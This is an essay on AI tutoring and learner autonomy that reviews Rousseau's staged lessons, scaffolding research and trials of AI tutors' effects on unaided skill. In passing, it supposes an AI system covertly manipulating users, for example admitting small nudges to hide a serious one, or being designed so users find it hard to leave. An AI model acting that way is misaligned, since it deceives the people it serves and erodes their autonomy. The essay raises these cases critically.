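The obvious remedy is disclosure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. As a rule of thumb, it is a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. Anthropic does not seem to have replaced the January document, since the online version still had essentially the same preface in late November 2026.

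Emile's tutor could not have explained the forest lesson during the walk without spoiling it, so the lesson shows the first warning sign, as would a harmless surprise party. He could have told Emile everything over lunch, though. Emile might have been annoyed about missing breakfast, but he would still have known how to find south, so the lesson probably passes the second half of the test.

The bean lesson does much worse. If Emile found out that the tutor had let him care for the plants while expecting Robert to destroy them, he would have good reason to feel betrayed, especially because the tutor had pretended to share his grief. He would also have to rethink what he had learned about property, since Robert's speech may have been part of the plan. He might also wonder what else the tutor had staged. So for any hidden influence, we can also ask how much of the lesson the learner would still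 accept after finding out how it was taught.

The rule of thumb has two weaknesses. First, it relies on the influencer's discomfort, and Rousseau was comfortable enough with his methods to publish them. An AI system that was sure it was helping might have no discomfort to notice. Second, a tutor who raises a pupil also shapes what will upset him. Emile might forgive anything his tutor did, just as a child whose parents punished every complaint may later be grateful for her upbringing. The rule is useful to an influencer who means well but might get carried away, but it offers little protection against one who doesn't mean well.

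Askell and colleagues present it only as a heuristic, and they also give a stricter rule that Claude should never try to create false impressions, whether through its words, its actions or what it chooses to emphasise. Emile's tutor breaks this rule in both the forest and the garden. An AI tutor that followed it could not pretend to be lost, even if it planned to tell the student the truth later.

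Disclosure can also be a way to gain influence. Rousseau advises a tutor who can't make his reasons clear to the pupil to admit even to faults he does not have, because the pupil will trust him more. An AI system could similarly admit to a few harmless nudges and use the resulting trust to hide a more serious one.

### When the learner cannot follow the detail

The tutor might instead have told Emile at the start that he would sometimes stage events to teach him. Employers do something similar when they tell staff to expect fake phishing emails without saying when. That warning is enough because the staff understand what sort of test it is, it covers only one part of their work, and they find out afterwards which emails were fake. But the tutor arranges nearly everything in Emile's life, so after a general warning Emile would have to either suspect every accident or forget the warning. Koralus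 expects people to ignore such warnings from AI, and compares a notice that a system "may contain nudges in the public interest" to the cookie banners that people click away.

A full explanation may not help either, if the learner can't follow it. Suppose an AI assistant uses thousands of signals to decide the order in which a woman sees her messages. It could list them all, and she might still not understand the order. But she may not need to know how it works. Patients rarely understand the chemistry of a drug, and they can still make a reasonable decision if they know what it is for, what it is likely to do to them and how to stop taking it. The assistant could tell her that it is holding back work messages until the morning because she sleeps better that way. It could also let her turn this off and see her messages in the order they arrived, which would give her something to check for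 herself, as Emile can check the shadows.

She would still have to trust that the assistant had told her about everything important, much as patients trust that someone has tested the drug. A general disclosure is therefore not enough by itself when she can't follow the details. It becomes much more acceptable if the arrangement serves one purpose she has agreed to, she can get a specific explanation whenever she asks, and she can see what would happen without the arrangement.

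Much of this teaching doesn't need to be secret. Rousseau also has Emile pretend to be Robinson Crusoe. The boy plans his stores, worries about his goats and becomes more eager to learn useful trades than the tutor is to teach them. The tutor encourages the game for this reason, but Emile knows he isn't on an island and could probably hear the tutor's reason without losing interest. An AI tutor could invite a student to imagine she is lost in a forest at noon and let her work out which way is south. She might remember the lesson less vividly than a boy who had missed his breakfast, but she would have agreed to it and would know who had designed it.

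## Withdrawing help as the learner improves

A student who can find south with a tutor beside her may still get lost when she walks alone. Good educators therefore give learners less help as they improve. Psychologists call the temporary help scaffolding and its gradual withdrawal fading. Human educators have a practical reason to withdraw help, because lessons end and children leave home. An AI system might be available for a person's whole life, so it matters whether fading would still make sense without that reason.

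### How a tutor's help should fade

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the metaphor of scaffolding in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, after watching a tutor teach thirty children, aged three to five, to build a pyramid. Its 21 wooden blocks lock together with pegs and holes. Any peg fits any hole, so there are many ways to go wrong, and four-year-olds can't build the pyramid on their own. The tutor let the children do as much as they could, tried verbal help before touching the blocks, and chose each next move based on how the last one had gone.

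A tutor of this kind has six jobs. She gets the child interested, simplifies the task, keeps the child working towards the goal, points out what matters, keeps frustration bearable and demonstrates when necessary. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) uses this research to think about software that people could teach. It quotes the 1976 paper's claim that a tutor needs two theories, one of the task and one of how this particular learner performs. An expert with only the first may give a perfect explanation when the learner can't use it. It also quotes the earlier paper's observation that children understand a goal before they can reach it. This matters for autonomy because a child who knows what the finished pyramid looks like can judge whether the tutor's help is getting her closer to it.

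Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, sorts a tutor's possible moves by how much control they take away from the child.

| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a general prompt | "Now you make something" |
| 2 | Gives a specific instruction | "Get four big blocks" |
| 3 | Indicates the materials | Points to the blocks |
| 4 | Prepares the next step | Turns two blocks so that the hole faces the peg |
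| 5 | Demonstrates | Puts two pairs together while the child watches |

If the child fails after one level of help, the tutor should immediately give more, and if the child succeeds, the next instruction should give less. Suppose a girl does nothing when the tutor tells her to get four big blocks. The tutor points to them and she picks them up. For the next layer the tutor goes back to words alone, and if these work too, a general prompt may be enough. By the end the tutor may sit silently while the girl builds. Wood calls this contingent teaching, because the help depends on the child's last attempt. As van de Pol points out, the level of control at one moment doesn't show whether a tutor is teaching contingently. A demonstration may suit a child who has just failed three times but not one who was about to manage alone.

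A computer can follow the same rules. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, built a program that taught algebra to 42 pupils aged fourteen and fifteen. If a pupil succeeded after a level 3 hint, her next hint would be at level 2, but if she asked for more help, it would be at level 4. The program couldn't detect confusion, so pupils had to ask for every hint. Among pupils who knew little algebra, those who tended to ask for help rather than risk a mistake learned more. But earlier research had found that weaker pupils are often less aware that they need help, or more reluctant to ask for it, so a helper that waits for requests may neglect the people who need it most.

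Some children can scaffold without training. In *The Why?*, a talk he first gave in 2002, Wood (2021) describes two six-year-olds pretending to shop. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded they couldn't afford an eraser costing 18 pence. The girl picked up the coin, told him it was ten, and slowly counted the pennies on from there. He then counted correctly, and the next day he solved a range of similar problems alone. Wood had chosen children who were close to grasping the idea, and most of the other helpers were less skilful.

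Wood was most impressed that the girl started the boy off and then held back. He thinks people feel a strong urge to step in when they see someone fail at something they can do themselves, and that resisting this urge all day is one reason teachers of young children go home exhausted.

### A famous experiment that did not replicate

Wood and a colleague first found support for the two rules in 1975, by watching mothers teach their four-year-olds to build the pyramid. The more often a mother followed the rules, the more her child could do alone afterwards. But the rules may have been easier to follow with children who learned quickly. So in 1978 Wood and two colleagues trained a tutor to teach in four ways and tried each on eight children. The children who had contingent teaching did far better than the rest. The experiment became one of the most influential in education, and teacher-training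 courses around the world adopted the method.

Nobody repeated the experiment directly for more than forty years. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) then repeated it with 285 three-year-olds in *What it takes to tutor*. They randomly assigned each child to demonstrations, spoken instructions, a mixture of the two, or contingent teaching, then asked the child to build the pyramid alone. The children who had contingent teaching did no better than the others. The tutors' lapses in following instructions do not explain this result, since they followed them about 69% of the time, almost the same as the 70% that Smit and colleagues give for the original study.

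The original result was probably a fluke. Hendrick reports in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that it implied differences of 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, far larger than changes in teaching method normally produce. Children in the other three groups did about as well in the replication as in 1978. The eight children in the original contingent group were the exception, and they had attempted the task much more often than anyone else. With so few children, the researchers could easily have put several unusually keen ones together by chance.

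In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says the new study does not show that scaffolding never works. She suggested to Hendrick that many three-year-olds may not be able to concentrate with an adult long enough to benefit. The experiment compared different ways of helping children before they had to build the pyramid alone. Since every child had to build alone at the end, it did not test whether tutors should withdraw their help. The replication therefore undermines a formula for adjusting help from moment to moment, but not the more basic idea that help should end.

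Human tutors struggle to follow the formula because they have to watch the child, remember what they themselves last said and respond at once. An AI tutor could do all of this reliably, but there is now little reason to expect that following the formula perfectly would make students more capable. Wood had come to think that the hard part was deciding when to step in at all, and said he couldn't tell in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle.

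### Care as preparation for acting alone

Deciding when to withdraw help requires some idea of what the help is for. Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, proposes that a carer tries to make things go as well as possible for someone later, when that person has to act alone. In his view, care differs from helping and teaching because it focuses on exploration and on building the person's abilities.

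Kleiman-Weiner published this account as a one-paragraph abstract without equations, so the formula here is a reconstruction. It borrows some notation from Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*. The carer chooses actions that

maximise E[ Σₜ (1 − Pₜ) × Uₜ ]

Uₜ is how well things go for the learner at time t. Pₜ is 1 if the carer is present at time t and 0 if not. Σ means we sum over all times, and E means we average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Whenever the carer is present, 1 − Pₜ is zero, so only the times when the learner is alone count.

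Taken literally, this would let a parent ignore a child's misery today as long as she flourished after leaving home. Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, describe care as helping learners survive now as well as thrive later. A fuller version of the objective would therefore drop the factor 1 − Pₜ and count every moment:

maximise E[ Σₜ Uₜ ]

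The carer's absence still matters in this version, because that is when the outcome depends on what the learner can do.

A parent can't observe how well a six-year-old will cope at thirty. Kleiman-Weiner accepts that carers can't pursue the objective directly, and says they instead shape the surroundings, reduce risks and let the learner explore safely. For example, a father might start teaching his daughter to drive in an empty car park. When the person is elderly, the aim becomes preserving abilities instead of increasing them. Elderly care may be the closer comparison for many adults who use AI, because they can already write a letter or plan a journey and could lose these abilities through disuse. Kleiman-Weiner also raises the possibility that AI systems will someday care for us.

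A learner needs both the skills and a reason to continue once the carer has gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated this problem with a program that moved around a small grid, where a simulated carer rewarded it for reaching a green square. When the researchers removed the carer halfway through, the program soon stopped reaching the square. They then built a second version that learned to predict the carer's rewards and used those predictions in their place. This version kept performing as well as before. When they gave it only a twelfth of the training data, however, it learned to move in loops that scored well on its faulty predictions, and it reached the square less often. Children differ from a program on a grid, but the simulation shows that good performance under supervision may be a poor guide to performance afterwards.

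Sundar and colleagues modelled a carer who plans further ahead, predicting how a learner will make decisions later and trying to improve the learner's beliefs now, even when this makes the immediate outcome worse. For example, a parent might let a child lose a game so that she learns the value of perseverance. According to the model, a carer should make this trade only if the learner will be able to use the knowledge later. People in their experiment likewise preferred improving a learner's knowledge to getting the present task done efficiently, but only when the knowledge would be useful in future. This is evidence that the model matches people's idea of good preparation, though people could be wrong about what actually prepares a child.

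### When parents take over

Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, ask how parents decide between waiting and doing the task themselves. In their model, a parent watches a child try to do something, such as open a box. The parent doesn't know how skilled the child is, but starts with an estimate and lowers it after each failure. "Bayesian" refers to this way of revising an estimate. Each further attempt costs time and patience, and success is worth more if the child achieves it alone. If p is the parent's current estimate of the child's chance on the next attempt, then

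value of waiting = −(cost of waiting) + p × (value of the child's own success) + (1 − p) × (value of the situation after another failure)

After another failure the parent again chooses between waiting and taking over, so the researchers calculate these values backwards from a distant point at which the parent is sure to have taken over. Because p falls with every failure, the result is simple. The parent should keep waiting as long as p is at least

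cost of waiting ÷ (value of the child's own success − value of taking over)

Suppose a mother starts by estimating her child's chance of succeeding on the next try at one half, as if she had already seen one success and one failure. Her estimate falls to a third after the first new failure, a quarter after the second and a fifth after the third. She values the child's own success at 10 and taking over at 5, and subtracts 1.5 for each wait. She should wait as long as the chance is at least 0.3, so she takes over after the second failure. If they are late for school and she subtracts 2 for each wait, she takes over after the first. If she still subtracts 1.5 but values the child's own success at 15, she takes over after the fifth.

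The researchers compared the model with what 60 parents did at an American children's museum. Their four- and five-year-old children had to put on unfamiliar hockey gear in eleven steps, such as fastening the straps of a shin guard. Beforehand, half the parents read a note saying that getting dressed helps children develop skills such as problem-solving. The other half read that it would help their children enjoy the museum.

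Parents took over more when a step was harder and when they thought their child was less capable, and less when they had read the note about learning. Harder steps led to many more takeovers among parents who doubted their child's ability (a regression coefficient of 0.89), but made no clear difference among parents who were confident in their child (0.12). The note also seemed to reduce takeovers mainly among the doubtful parents, though the evidence for this was weaker.

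The experiment gives good evidence that the note changed parents' behaviour, because the researchers chose at random who would read it. The evidence about parents' beliefs is weaker. Parents rated their child's ability only after the dressing task, so some may have given a low rating because they had just watched the child struggle or had ended up doing most of the work. The model's close match to the data is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new families would be, because the researchers adjusted two numbers in the model to fit the same 60 families.

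The model also leaves out any improvement in the child's skill while she tries, so a failed attempt can only take up time and lower the parent's opinion of her. Practice can count as a benefit only through the extra value the parent puts on the child's own success. An AI system that decided this way whether to help someone write a report would usually take over at once, since it could finish in seconds and the person might need all afternoon. It would hold back only if its designers or the user had told it that doing the work herself was worth a great deal to the user.

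### What happens to children when adults take over

The value of withdrawing help depends partly on how takeovers affect people. In experiments with young children, Leonard and colleagues (2021), in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over*, found that children persisted less after an adult took over a difficult task than after an adult taught them or left them alone. The comparison with teaching suggests that help in itself did not reduce persistence. But the study measured persistence soon after the takeover, so it does not show that takeovers make children less independent as they grow up.

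Good teaching can also discourage exploration. In an experiment published in 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy that squeaked, lit up, played music and had a hidden mirror. An adult who seemed to know the toy showed some children how to make it squeak. With others, she broke off right after demonstrating the squeak, appeared to set it off by accident, or demonstrated nothing. Children who received the full lesson found an average of about 0.7 of the other three features, compared with about 1.2 in the other groups.

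These children sensibly concluded that if a knowledgeable teacher shows you one feature, there are probably no others worth showing. Children did not conclude this when the teacher had to break off, since she might have had more to show. A second experiment found that children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching her teach an adult.

The more a teacher knows, the more reasonable it is to conclude that the lesson covered everything important. Someone who asks a very capable AI system how to treat back pain may assume that the three treatments it lists are the only serious ones. She would be more likely to keep looking if the system told her that it had left some out, as the children were when the lesson seemed unfinished. Full answers may therefore make people less curious even when they are accurate, and a helper can partly prevent this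 by saying what its answer does not cover.

In *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting*, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 238 articles with about 126,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.3 between parents' support for autonomy and children's well-being. This moderate association would account for about 9% of the differences in well-being between children. Supporting a child's autonomy also includes explaining rules, offering choices and taking her feelings seriously, so the result isn't evidence about stepping back in particular.

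It also doesn't show that the parenting caused the well-being. Parents probably give more freedom to children who are already coping well. The hockey experiment suggests how strong this effect could be, because parents who thought their child was capable took over much less. Even if takeovers did no harm, children whose parents often took over would tend to be less capable, because their difficulties would have prompted the takeovers. Parents and children also share genes. Some studies ask the same person about both the parenting and the child's well-being, so a cheerful teenager may rate both highly. Researchers could learn more by giving parents the note about learning, which does change their behaviour, and checking a year later whether the children had become more persistent.

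### Help today or skill later

Even if takeovers reduce a child's later skill, they may be worth it. Suppose a father can tie his daughter's skates or let her try. If he ties them, they have a 0.95 chance of staying tied today, but she will have only a 0.30 chance of tying them successfully each later time she is alone. If he lets her try, her chance is 0.40 today and 0.70 each later time she is alone. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity her later chance doesn't change with further practice. The table shows how many successes he can expect under each choice, counting today.

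| Later attempts alone | If he takes over today | If he steps back today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 3.95 | 7.40 |

Stepping back reduces expected successes today by 0.55 and adds 0.40 for each later attempt she makes alone, so it takes at least two such attempts to produce a net gain. A father who thought only about today would always tie the skates. If he considered only the formula with 1 − Pₜ, he would never tie them as long as she was going to be alone at some point.

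Now suppose she will skate ten more times, and he may or may not be there. When he is, he will tie the skates, with a 0.95 chance of success whatever he did today, so today's choice affects only the later sessions when she is alone. If the chance of her being alone at each session is q, stepping back gains 10 × q × 0.40 over the ten sessions and still loses 0.55 today. It is the better choice only if q is greater than 0.1375. He should therefore let her practise if he expects to miss two of the ten sessions, but tie the skates if he expects to miss only one.

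### A helper that never leaves

For a helper that is always present, q is zero. The formula with 1 − Pₜ then gives zero whatever the helper does, so it offers no guidance. Under the fuller version, the helper should take over every time. The girl would never learn to tie her skates, and by this standard that would not be a failure. Kleiman-Weiner's account explains why human carers should promote independence, but it depends on their one day being absent.

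A defender of the account could reply that no helper is always available, since systems break down, companies close and people forget to charge their phones. In the example, stepping back is the better choice once the expected number of later unaided attempts exceeds about 1.4. If someone will need a skill a thousand times, the practice is justified even if she is without the system on only two of those occasions. Attempts with higher stakes also count for more, so a single one may be enough, as when someone has to find her way down a mountain after her phone dies.

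This reply gives even a very reliable system a good reason to teach people some things. But the reason is weaker for skills that people rarely need, and it weakens further as systems improve. A helper's own actions can also change q. A company that made its assistant available on every device would weaken the case for teaching its users anything, and the objective would not penalise the company for this. The objective could even favour making the assistant harder to leave, since a user who always has the assistant can rely on the 0.95.

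In such a case, the objective favors independence only if it includes independence as a good in itself. In the skating example, suppose the father will always be there, but he could let his daughter tie the skates today and on all ten later occasions. She could expect 7.40 successes, compared with 10.45 if he always tied them. He should let her do it only if each success of her own is worth at least about 1.4 times as much as one of his. The 1.4 depends on invented numbers, but the objective would need some such bonus to favor independence whenever the helper is always present and always better at the task.

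That bonus should not apply to everything, because people can rely on others for clean water and phone repairs and still be autonomous. The value of doing something oneself also varies from person to person, so a helper should ask an adult whether she wants to do the task herself before withholding help.

For some choices, it is hard to say what a system could succeed at by taking over. If part of what a woman wants is to choose her own career, a system that chose it for her would not satisfy that wish, even if 95% of its choices were good ones.

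## What learners can do once an AI tutor is taken away

If a tutor is meant to make a learner more capable, the natural test is what she can do without it, because her results with the tutor include the tutor's work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they did later on their own. People who had asked the AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. But the participants chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning who gets help.

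### A chatbot in the maths classroom

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school took part in four ninety-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher explained a topic at the board, the students practised, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without laptops, books or notes.

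The groups differed only in how they practised. The control group used textbooks and class notes. Another group used GPT Base, which was GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. The last group used GPT Tutor, the same model with hidden instructions designed by teachers. It gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solution to each problem.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the unaided exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor therefore prevented the harm, but students' higher practice scores with it led to no detectable benefit on the exam.

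Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, although GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. The GPT Base group wrongly thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done better than they had.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it gave hints, and it had the right solutions. The trial is often cited as evidence that hints teach better than answers, but some of the harm may have come from practising with wrong answers. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would get nearly all school mathematics right, though students would still be tempted to copy. A new trial could separate the two causes by comparing a tutor that always gives correct answers with one that gives only hints.

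### Learning to program with AI

Experienced professionals can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code for writing programs that handle several jobs at once. According to AI Productivity, the 52 participants were professional software engineers who had 35 minutes for two tasks. Some could ask GPT-4o, which is also an old model now, while the others had only web search and documentation. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz.

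Anthropic reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap of about 0.74 standard deviations is large, but the estimate is imprecise because the trial had only 52 people. The engineers with AI finished their work in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

The engineers without AI ran into more errors. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* suggests that these errors helped them understand how the library worked. Among the engineers with AI, those who handed over the whole task scored lowest, while those who asked it to explain concepts learned more. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were keener to learn.

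### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Other trials have had better results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a model trained for teaching. LearnLM asked questions to help the pupil find the mistake.

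The pupils then moved on to a new topic and answered its first question before getting any more help. After tutoring by LearnLM, 66.2% got it right, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The estimated advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM may have been no better.

A human tutor also checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76% with little or no change. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. The trial is therefore good evidence for AI tutoring in which a person decides when to stop, but weaker evidence for AI tutoring alone. Google has since built LearnLM's abilities into its Gemini models, so the version in the trial is out of date.

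Several later trials left out the human supervisor:

- Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, gave students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Some had one of 13 AI tutors, some had a human tutor on a video call, and some watched unrelated videos.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it, with or without AI.
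- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, added an AI tutor to a textbook for students preparing for an exam.
- Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports trials in which people did maths, reading and other tasks with AI and then without it.
- Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped university instructors build AI tools for their own courses.

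The table compares learners who had AI with those who did not. All were tested without AI. The figure for Liu's trials comes from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research.

| Trial | Learners | AI | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students in 55 classes | Tools designed by instructors, 2025–26 | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
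| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 students | 13 AI tutors, mostly recent models | 6.15 percentage points higher |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Mostly ChatGPT with GPT-4o (old) | 0.28 standard deviations higher; 0.21 a week later |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | An AI tutor | 0.23 standard deviations higher |
| Liu | 1,222 people | An AI assistant | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |

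The trial by Li and colleagues is the most important of these because it lasted for whole terms and used real exams, mostly on paper under supervision. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using their AI tools at once and which would wait a term, then compared how much each group's exam scores had changed from earlier years. An effect of 0.32 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59, because the thousands of students were in only a few dozen classes. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish one.

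Li and colleagues credit the result to letting instructors design the tools. They may be right, but no class in the trial used a centrally designed tool for comparison. Most instructors also made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked.

In the GRE trial, the AI tutors' advantage over no tutoring was about one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Overall, their students gained about as much as the human tutors' students, though Northcutt and colleagues could establish this for the maths but not the verbal section. The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they would remember a month later.

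Few trials tested people after a long delay. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, there was still a gain a week later, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068). Fan describes a study of 120 people in which those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot access scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

### Why the results differ

The most popular explanation is that people learn only when they do the thinking themselves rather than leaving it to the AI. In Liu's trials, the losses were concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. People also gave up sooner once the AI was gone, much as young children persisted less after an adult took over. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had the AI write for them handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were no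 better. Students who had used the AI for explanations kept most of their advantage on the test. However, only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten students, had relied on it purely to do the work.

Fan accepts that the evidence consistently supports this but notes that no trial has randomly assigned how much thinking people do. Researchers can assign students a tutor that gives hints or one that gives answers freely, but some students may use the hints passively, and others may carefully check every answer.

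Restricting access doesn't always help either. Fischer and colleagues made some students read on their own before they could use the AI tutor. Students who could use it throughout did significantly better. Perhaps students who got stuck early learned little from the rest of the reading. This result doesn't contradict the Turkish one, which concerned what help students got rather than when they could get it.

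Better models will not necessarily change these patterns. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. Both are now old, and newer models may well be better teachers, as the GRE trial suggests, but they also write better answers for learners to copy.

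### Answering, asking, or adjusting the help

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for when an AI tutor should help. In the study, 131 adults each wrote three short Python programs, each with a tutor that followed a different rule. All three tutors ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

One tutor answered every question and wrote code on request. Another only asked questions, and gave content only if the learner gave up or had been stuck for a long time. The adaptive tutor raised and faded its help, as a scaffolding tutor should. It treated each program as a handful of decisions. In a program that calculates bus fares, for example, the learner has to decide whether to add the peak surcharge before or after the discount. If she asked the tutor to decide, it worked through these steps:

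1. It named the decision and pointed to where she could find the answer.
2. If that didn't help, it asked again with a specific hint.
3. If she was still stuck, it worked through a smaller problem of the same kind and asked her to apply the idea to her own.
4. If that failed too, it made this one decision for her, explained it and moved on.

As soon as she made use of the help, the tutor went back to the first step for the next decision.

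| | Tutor that answers | Tutor that only asks | Adaptive tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's plan or code | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Sessions in which the tutor ended up giving the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

People using the adaptive tutor thought about the approach as much as people whose tutor only asked questions. They were also less frustrated, and their tutor did more of the writing. This suggests that a tutor can do a lot of the work as long as the learner makes the decisions first. But Hou and colleagues did not test what people could do afterwards without a tutor, and they analysed only those who had finished all three programs. Contingent teaching did no better than other methods when researchers repeated the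 pyramid experiment, so it would be unwise to assume that the adaptive tutor's users learned more.

The hardest part was knowing when to reduce help. A human tutor can watch a child pick up the right block, but a chatbot has only what the learner types to go on. Hou and colleagues examined 515 moments at which the adaptive tutor had reduced its help, and the learner had answered its question in only 282 of them. Others had pasted in some code or just said they were fine. Whether the message concerned the right decision mattered most. When learners wrote about a different one, the tutor later had to settle 65% of the decisions still open (a figure based on only twenty decisions), compared with 30% when they fully explained the right one.

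Current models may be fairly good at working out what a learner doesn't know, at least in simple settings. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models the route that a simulated learner had taken through a network of points worth different rewards. Each model could then reveal one connection to help the learner find a better route. Most models chose as if they had inferred which connections the learner didn't know about. However, the simulated learner always did the best it could with what it knew, which a tired student may not do.

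### Students who don't want to be taught

A tutor's questions only help if the student engages with them. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this engagement in 9,490 chats. Some came from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI tutors, and others from chatbots that real students used. An AI model rated how far each student followed the tutor's lead, from −1 (ignored it) to +1 (followed it fully). Two people reviewed a sample of the chats and agreed with about 79% of the ratings.

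Average scores in the four benchmarks ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, but two of them used software to simulate every student. When real students used chatbots instructed to guide them, the averages were 0.30 and 0.36 on two platforms and 0.68 on a third, whose chats were hand-picked as examples of good use. With ordinary chatbots, the average was about zero. A tutor that does well on a benchmark may therefore do much less for a student who just asks for the answer.

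Neagu and colleagues point out that ignoring the tutor isn't always bad. A student who has already struggled for hours may need the answer, and one who changes the subject may know better than the tutor what she needs to learn. Their ratings can't distinguish these students from those who just want to finish, because the chats don't show what anyone learned.

The major chatbots let users choose between guidance and a finished answer. In 2025, OpenAI introduced study mode in ChatGPT, Google introduced Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic introduced a learning mode in Claude. In these modes, the chatbot asks questions, gives hints and explains in steps. All three were optional at launch, and a ChatGPT user could turn study mode off mid-conversation and ask for the solution. Many students probably would. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's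 guardrails when they could.

Schools could ask for a study mode that pupils can't switch off, but a pupil could still open another chatbot. For adults, being able to switch it off is part of what makes the teaching voluntary. A student who doesn't trust herself to leave study mode on could be allowed to lock it on until her homework is finished, like a gambler who asks an AI system to block betting sites for a month. An exam without AI also gives students a reason to leave the mode on.

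### Skill, checking the AI, and independent judgement

Almost all of these trials measured skill at tasks with a known answer, such as solving an equation. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 earlier studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. AI tutoring can clearly improve this kind of skill, although AI help can also reduce it.

A different outcome is the ability to tell when the AI is wrong. It is easy to assume that this comes with skill, and to some extent it must, because someone who can't do algebra will struggle to spot a bad solution. But a student may be able to solve problems and still accept whatever a trusted tutor tells her. The evidence here is much thinner and mostly indirect:

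- In the Turkish trial, students copied answers that were wrong about half the time.
- In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, the AI group did worst, relative to the others, on questions about finding errors in code.
- *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people given bad advice by an AI system decided worse than they would have alone, and that adding explanations did little to help.
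- In the GRE trial, students could dispute a tutor's answers to its own practice questions. In maths, they disputed fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred, which suggests that they noticed some bad ones. But nobody checked whether the disputed answers were wrong.

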